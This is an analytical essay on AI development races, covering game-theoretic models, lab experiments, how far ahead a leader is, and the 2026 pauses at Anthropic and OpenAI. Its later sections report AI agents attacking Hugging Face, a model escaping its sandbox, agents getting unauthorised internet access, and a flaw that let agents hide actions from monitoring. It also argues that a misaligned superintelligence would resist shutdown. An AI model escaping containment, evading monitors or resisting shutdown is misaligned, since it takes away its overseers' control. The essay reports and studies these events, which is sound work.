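Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing any safety level below s − d. Its payoff is then just under s − d, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

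(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = min(1, d/e). If it took more care, the follower would skip enough precautions to get ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues get the same result but explain it in only a sentence or two. Emery-Xu and colleagues recover it as a special case of a more general model and add that the follower chooses (1 − e) times the leader's safety. When d is less than e, this choice makes the two teams' scores equal, so the leader would lose if it added any more precautions.

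If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would do better by winning with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth nearly 0.4 to it, than by letting the leader win, which is worth only 0.3. If the gap grows to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the gap is 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

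The model shows that competitors who fully understand the danger, and would all prefer to avoid it, can still choose to take the risk. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured d or e for real developers. It also gives implausible results at some extremes. For example, if two teams are exactly level and have any enmity at all, both abandon safety altogether and disaster is certain.

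### More teams and more information

The worked example assumes that the teams know the gap between them. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. In each case a team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

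| Whose capability each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three rows. The reason is clearest when the teams have no information. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning, and its own lack of safety harms it only if it wins. The more rivals a team has, the less it expects to lose by taking risks. The teams choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that value is more than 1.

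More teams can lower the danger when each knows only its own capability, because the teams that take risks are then the weak ones, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. If µ is 8 instead of 2, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five. Other research supports the more usual result, that more teams raise the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

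More surprisingly, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities are perfectly safe in the table but become dangerous once they find out. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about one another, but they qualify this later in the paper. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78% if each team knows only its own capability to 67% if each also knows the other's. Teams are always at least as safe when none knows any team's capability, but it is hard to see how a serious developer could remain that ignorant.

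#### When the better team can lose

In the original model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make the probability that team 1 wins

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k is a team's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

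When luck decides almost everything, a team gains little by cutting corners, so it takes full precautions. Risk generally rises as races become more decisive, meaning that luck matters less. Decisiveness also affects whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and compete harder. In the numerical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues use most, openness makes the race safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above that.

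They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could work, and the United States then spent heavily on building one. It tested the bomb in 1945 even though some of its physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model but is a weak test of it, because the United States had also entered the Second World War in the meantime.

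False information helped drive the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this race.

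They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, its own precautions protect a careful team less, so the team takes fewer of them. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies train and release powerful systems at about the same time and none of them stops because a rival finished first.

### When better safety knowledge backfires

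Competitors in these models choose a level of safety once. In reality they can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies two states with this option. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt both states. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

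Stafford and colleagues find that safety research on the most powerful version can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can be content to wait. If the risk is less than about 17%, both deploy immediately.

Suppose researchers reduce the risk from 21% to 16%. With the paper's other settings, the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. (The 4% assumes that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that is stable for both.) The overall chance rises because, although each use of the technology is safer, the states now use it when they would previously have held back. Economists call this risk compensation. Further improvements would lower the overall risk, but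 they would have to be large just to bring it back to about 4%.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons. When they wrote, the major military powers had refrained from fielding such weapons, partly for fear that they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to use them while serious risks remained. Similarly, a company might release an AI model it had considered too dangerous because a new safety technique makes the risk seem acceptable.

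Safety research is not generally harmful, however. Bitter rivals may deploy the dangerous version anyway, in which case making it safer helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share their results until they can greatly reduce the risk, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

Their model also suggests that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. A state that is behind may gamble on its technology if enmity is high and the technology is good enough to win. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state so far behind that gambling would be futile tends to wait. Greater enmity, however, never makes the race safer in this model.

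The results hold even if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford and colleagues mention the US military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. A country in a hurry may accept heavy losses of its own, and it has even less reason to worry about harm to others.

#### Can competitors slow down?

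Companies that compete for years can respond to each other's behaviour, which might let them slow down without a formal agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm's technology exceeds what current safety methods can handle, and those methods improve with time.

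In one pattern of behaviour, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety methods or its rival catches up. If the firms are tied, both pause when they are slightly beyond the safe level but race when they are far beyond it. Competition therefore does not have to keep both firms racing all the time, although even a leader that pauses accepts some danger.

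In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two such firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues' model could not capture this harm from secrecy because it covers a single contest, in which ignorance may stop a team from gambling. Firms that hope to hold back together for years need to see whether the other is doing so.

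### Less time for safety research

Racing may also leave developers less time for safety work, even if they don't cut their safety budgets. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the pace of AI development. Researchers would then have half as long to learn from systems at each level of capability before more dangerous ones arrive. Other things being equal, they would have made less progress on safety by the time AI reached each new level.

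Racing is likely to do more damage the harder it is to make AI safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula in which the chance of having made AI safe after time τ is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. Suppose a year's work would give an 80% chance of success. Half a year would then give only 55%. If the problem were easier and a year gave a 99% chance, half a year would still give 90%.

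Advocates of racing can reply, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves note, that safety researchers need capable models to study, because what they learn from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Capable AI could also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher to work on aligning more powerful systems, and Google DeepMind has also emphasised using AI to help oversee AI. If safety progress depends on capability progress, slowing capability would also slow safety.

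In terms of the formula, the reply works if doubling the pace of development at least doubles λ, because the extra learning would then make up for the lost time. But a slower developer eventually gets the same capable models, and has longer to use them before the next generation replaces them. The reply is therefore a good argument for building models that are useful for safety research and then staying at that level for a long time, which a close rival makes difficult. A developer that reached that level well before its rivals could gain time if it was willing to stop there.

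The ability to stop also affects how useful safety research is. Much of this research tests models for dangerous capabilities or hidden goals. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, discovering that a system is unsafe does little good if competition makes it impossible to hold the system back. A race that halves the time for safety research could therefore reduce its benefit by much more than half.

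AI can speed up some kinds of preparation much more than others. Legislatures do not deliberate twice as fast when models improve twice as fast, and governments may need years to negotiate an agreement they trust. Technical alignment also would not keep powerful AI away from terrorists or make a losing country accept defeat. The reply about capable models therefore covers only part of what people need time for.

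### Simulation games and experiments

The models show that racing could reduce safety. They can't show that real people would behave this way, so researchers have put people in imaginary races.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Participants play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, that are trying to develop radically transformative AI. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Afterwards, an independent specialist led the game's three senior facilitators through a structured discussion of what they had seen.

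The facilitators recalled that the companies in the games generally ended up racing. Company players stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own work. Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. Players found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government pushed them. Even when they had agreed to slow down, deception was common. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

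The gap between what company players told governments and what they did is suggestive, but the game is weak evidence that competition caused it. The game deliberately puts players in something like a race, so it is unsurprising that they raced. The facilitators ran no sessions without rivals for comparison, and "generally" and "often" are their impressions rather than counts. The game is partly meant to make participants aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may influence how they play. The players also knew that nothing they did could hurt anyone.

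Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a more controlled test. Paired participants chose each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A participant who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

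The results did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%. A separate measure of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with estimated odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. People who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often than people who were behind, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

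The pattern is plausible, and the response to an opponent's choices resembles the two companies cutting their testing in turn, but it still needs to be predicted in advance and tested in a new experiment. Every participant had a rival, so this experiment could not show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The rules made Unsafe faster, so it also could not show whether caution slows real AI development. The setback affected only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster might harm everyone.

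A better test of whether racing raises the risk would have some participants develop alone and others develop side by side with no prize for finishing first. If both groups chose Unsafe as often as the racers, competition would not be the cause of the unsafe choices.

Researchers have also had language models play two-player and multiplayer versions of this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the models' strategies were more extreme than people's. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants, and the difference would matter more directly if companies began to let AI systems make their competitive decisions.

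None of these studies includes data on a real developer with money and a reputation at stake. How companies have behaved when a rival was close behind is better evidence, though harder to interpret.

### Does caution always cost speed?

All of this depends on a trade-off that the models assume. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, one unit of safety always costs one unit of progress. Suppose it costs t units instead, so that the team with the highest c − ts wins. To overtake, the follower must now set its safety below s − d/t, and the earlier derivation gives

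s = min(1, d/(te)).

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60% when t, which measures how much safety slows development, is 1. It falls to 20% when t is 0.5. Once t is 0.4 or less, it makes sense for the leader to choose complete safety, and the danger from racing disappears even though safety still slows development. If safety work speeds development up, neither team has any reason to skimp on it.

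There is probably no single value of t for AI, because some precautions set a company back much more than others. Customers want a model that reliably does what they ask, so a company may gain from making its system better behaved. Good security can stop rivals from stealing the work that put the company ahead. Competition could encourage both. But a company that waits three months to look for a rare and catastrophic failure, or decides not to release a profitable model at all, gives its rivals time to catch up, and its customers may never notice the difference.

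Stafford and colleagues take a similar view of military technology. They accept that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes also be the safest in certain respects, while a trade-off remains in others. They claim only that serious trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying. That is enough for race risk to exist, but not enough to show how large the risk is.

It also suggests that race pressure will reduce some kinds of safety more than others. A company under pressure is most likely to cut precautions that take time, bring in no customers and protect mainly other people. It might spend more on safety overall while neglecting the precautions that matter most in a catastrophe, so its total safety budget would be a poor guide to the danger.

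Developers and governments can change the trade-off as well as respond to it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage. Cheaper and faster safety tests would also help, because a developer would lose less of its lead by running them. But Stafford and colleagues' warning still applies. If a company uses a cheaper safety method to release a more powerful model sooner, each release may be safer while the race as a whole remains just as dangerous.

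## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions and still win. People who want their own side to race often argue that a real company or country far enough ahead could likewise stop for a while, make its systems safe and still finish first. This works only if the lead is long enough for the safety work and the leader is willing to use it that way.

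### How a lead could buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays about the approach of superintelligence, that the United States should have a healthy lead over China so that researchers have time to find new ways of training models to behave well. The usual method relies on people rating the models' answers, and he expects it to fail once AI is more capable than the raters. AI might help researchers find the new methods.

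Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants more time. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

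Neither Anthropic nor the United States leads by enough to slow down alone for a year or two. In a second essay, in November, Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He therefore wants rivals to slow down together. Developers would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether each company was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, the United States would protect its lead over China by restricting chip exports and preventing theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic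 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to give up part of its lead, whereas Amodei wants it to keep its lead, with everyone else either slowing down too or finding it harder to catch up.

#### A twelve-month problem and a four-month lead

Suppose a safety problem takes twelve months to fix and the nearest rival is four months behind. If the leader stops improving its AI to work on the problem and the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after four months, when the fix still needs another eight. The leader can finish the fix without being overtaken only if the rival slows down, either by agreement or for its own reasons.

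Slowing down gives the leader no more extra time than stopping would. With a four-month lead, a leader working at half speed stays ahead for eight months, but it makes four months' worth of progress in that time, so it still delays the dangerous systems by only four months. A leader that uses its whole lead on one problem also has none left for the next.

The leader can wait longer if its rival depends on it for ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't copy methods that American companies had already paid to test. A rival that moved at half its normal speed without a leader to copy would need eight months to close a four-month gap. At a third of its normal speed it would need twelve months, which would give the leader time to finish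 the repair.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. If American companies finished their models on schedule but released them six months later, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from them, so the real American lead might not shrink and could even grow. If the companies instead limited their computing power or their use of AI to do research, the United States would lose part of its lead, though probably not all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first getting China's agreement. But delaying release by six months adds less than six months for safety research, because companies can keep improving their AI in private and may build the most dangerous systems as early as before.

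Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, measures the United States' lead over China in computing power instead of months, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI. In the formula that Ord discusses, two developers with equally good software and equal computing power improve at the same rate. The United States could therefore keep pace by using about a ninth of its computing power for AI research, even if China used all of its own. Waiting also doesn't use up a lead in chips, whereas it does use up a lead in months.

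Parrack acknowledges that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, and that export controls might fail. The first problem could be serious. If four American companies each had a quarter of the country's computing power, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a Chinese national project and would also be racing against the other three.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks no existing lead is nearly long enough to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that doing so would take many years of slower progress. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.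 So even a critic of racing sees some value in a lead as a fallback if diplomacy fails.

### Would the leader use the time?

A lead gives the leader time to wait, but the leader may still not want to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race has an end, and a team gains nothing from winning by more than it needs to. Real companies, however, keep earning money from being ahead. If Arbel and Tokson are right that an AI race has no end, a company may never feel that it can give up any of its lead.

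In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has had little choice.

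A lead can also make rivals hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks a leading company can also push its rivals to improve their safety. When someone chooses Anthropic over another employer because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Mowshowitz replies that a company can have this influence from second place, and Amodei partly accepts this. If so, the chance to influence rivals is a good reason for a company to keep high standards, but it gives the company little reason to be in front.

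The reaction to a larger lead could be more dangerous between countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would respond if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China cut corners on safety, a wider lead could make the American project safer but the Chinese one more dangerous.

A pause might provoke the same response. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the rival sprints to overtake it. Making the rival more afraid of a catastrophe prevents this in the model, but taking away its chips does not. The columnist complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests, in partial reply, that a rival that relies on following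 the leader may be unable to sprint for long once the leader stops. Showing China evidence of the danger would still be worthwhile, because a rival that fears for its own safety needs less monitoring.

Theft can eliminate a lead before the leader has used it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a software engineer's blog, an unauthorised group got access to Anthropic's model Mythos in April 2026, on the same day the company announced that the model was too dangerous for the public.

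A leader could spend the first part of its lead on security. If a theft would cut a four-month lead to one month, spending one month to prevent it would leave the leader with three. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that no AI company could protect itself against the most capable states within a few months, so this approach works better against ordinary thieves than against a determined government.

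Finally, the leader may not know when to stop. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, repeats his view that the driver must stop, since a car slowed to 50 km/h could still go over the edge. But if a leader with only four months to spare stops while its systems are still harmless, it will have no time left when they become dangerous.

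Amodei proposes setting limits in advance. A government agency would block the training or use of models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he doesn't say what those levels should be. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its decisions to involve disputed judgments, because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

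Outside evaluators could help, since they have less to gain from carrying on. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Tech Trenches reports METR's estimate that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If even people inside a company can't tell whether progress is slightly faster or three times as fast, the company will find it hard to say how many months it has before it must stop. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't easily check the estimate.

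### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that its decision to pause depends on having a significant lead. This turns the argument for using a lead into a rule. Competition is the natural explanation, since a company that pauses without a lead may fall behind. But such a rule protects least when a race is closest. If two companies with the same rule were level, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their systems were. By June, according to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic had also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse.

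Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits the argument best. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic believed it was well ahead and delayed a product it considered dangerous, a decision that can be explained without regulation. It apparently lost some of its lead but stayed near the front. In September, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* still described Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominated frontier AI.

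This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Amodei gave his account months later, while defending his company, and it compares what happened with a release that never took place. A company can also keep a model from its customers while using it to build the next one. Giving up months of sales is a real sacrifice, but it may not delay dangerous capabilities for as long.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 because of incidents with its models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according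 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is less than a tenth of a four-month lead. OpenAI also shelved a release that autumn, which could have set it back more than the pause if customers went elsewhere. It is hard to say how much ground OpenAI lost, because nobody knows how far it would have got otherwise.

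These pauses suggest that a company doesn't need a wide lead to stop briefly. OpenAI stopped despite having close competitors, because it had found that it could not contain its own systems. It probably had other motives too. An incident that affects outsiders can bring lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, so a company might pause to protect itself even if it cared little about the larger danger.

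OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and the company patched the software and tightened its networks before resuming. This supports Amodei's claim that current models give researchers useful things to do with extra time. But repairing known kinds of weakness is easier than finding out whether a model has dangerous goals. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found several more vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

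#### The response to Amodei's call

Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed his September essay, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI too. Some of the pressure came from employees of AI companies, in an open letter also titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

Agreeing in principle requires little, though, and Altman qualified his agreement. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that he backed safety evaluations and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared safety standards but also argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal has no numerical limit or timetable. Google does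 not seem to have slowed its releases since September. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on one index of coding ability.

The American and Chinese governments each saw slowing down AI development as a concession to the other. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

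The US government did accept some of the less demanding measures. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting incidents. These measures could make a later agreement easier to verify, but they don't require anyone to wait.

#### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy. He said no specific security incident had prompted the delay.

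Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it becomes better at detecting misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to move more than 100 others, and reported fixing over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents these measures as experiments that Anthropic can change.

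He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If all progress stopped, six weeks would use up about a third of a four-month lead, but Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland's model therefore estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, the delay had very little effect on Anthropic's lead or on when the danger arrives. It could still be useful if it makes the next model harder to steal or better aligned.

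The 14-day wait may do more. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström harshly criticizes the wait and imagines a future in which Anthropic's models reach a dangerous level after only six more generations. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and less if they overlapped with other work.

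Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the initial wait would provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei asked for in September. A clear advantage of the law over a voluntary wait is that a company would not lose ground to American rivals that also had to obey it.

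Competition may explain part of Anthropic's delay as well, because better security protects the company's lead from theft. Anthropic also had to consider investors. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The prospectus described the delay as a measure against theft and warned that safety work could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. When Amodei announced the delay as a safety measure five weeks later, the shares rose about 7%. Investors evidently did not think Anthropic had given up much, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

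A stronger objection from Tech Trenches is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining begins. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. But outsiders cannot tell whether it delayed the plan for safety or would have missed the date anyway.

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If companies are more careful when they have a comfortable lead, Google's recent releases should make Anthropic less willing to wait. If Anthropic extends the delay with Google close behind, that would suggest it based the decision on something other than the size of its lead.

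## Does the risk of losing control of AI depend on who builds it first?

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run to work on alignment and security, while Google kept releasing models. Such caution makes a company a safer winner only if extra care can keep a superintelligence under control. If nobody knows how to control one, a cautious developer will lose control of it just as a reckless one would.

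### The view that the builder makes no difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers, take this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare quotes their central claim that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

Their argument, reported by Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, begins with the claim that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't understand the software they are building, and that their work resembles alchemy more than science. Rendall and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. Training rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants, but reveals little about why the system does it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour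 in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

The argument also needs a reason to think that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous whatever its goals. Power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so such a system might resist shutdown and take things people need without being hostile to anyone, whichever country built it. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill.

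Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it could still matter who is ahead. They describe what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with current methods, and a leader who believed them would wait for better ones. On their view, a leader who didn't believe them and went ahead would achieve almost nothing with extra safety work, but one who waited could save everyone, provided that nobody else went ahead instead.

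Many researchers are less certain of disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Some much more optimistic writers suggest that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Who built it first would not matter in that case either, because every system would turn out well. But this assumes that intelligent beings converge on the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute, and that the AI would act on them.

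### Care and speed

The builder therefore matters most if the problem is neither hopeless nor trivial. The formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* illustrates this. It puts the chance of failure at exp(−λτ), which falls with faster learning (λ) or more time (τ). Suppose a careful developer learns about safety twice as fast as a careless one, and hurrying halves the time available to either. The table starts from invented figures for a careless developer that doesn't hurry and derives the rest from them.

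| Difficulty of the problem | Careless and hurried | Careless, unhurried | Careful but hurried | Careful, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 99% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Moderate | 71% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Fairly easy | 14% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |

The risk depends on both who develops the AI and how fast they work, and people who want the more careful side to win often confuse the two effects. In the moderate case, replacing a careless developer with a careful one lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 25% if neither hurries, and from 71% to 50% if both do. But hurrying doubles the careful developer's chance of failure from 25% to 50%, the same as that of a careless developer who doesn't hurry.

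Any comparison of the two sides therefore has to consider how fast each would go as well as how much care it would take. In the very hard case, differences between the sides in care or speed don't matter much, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

### What a safer builder would do differently

Effort on safety raises the rate of learning in this formula, but developers can differ in other ways that it leaves out.

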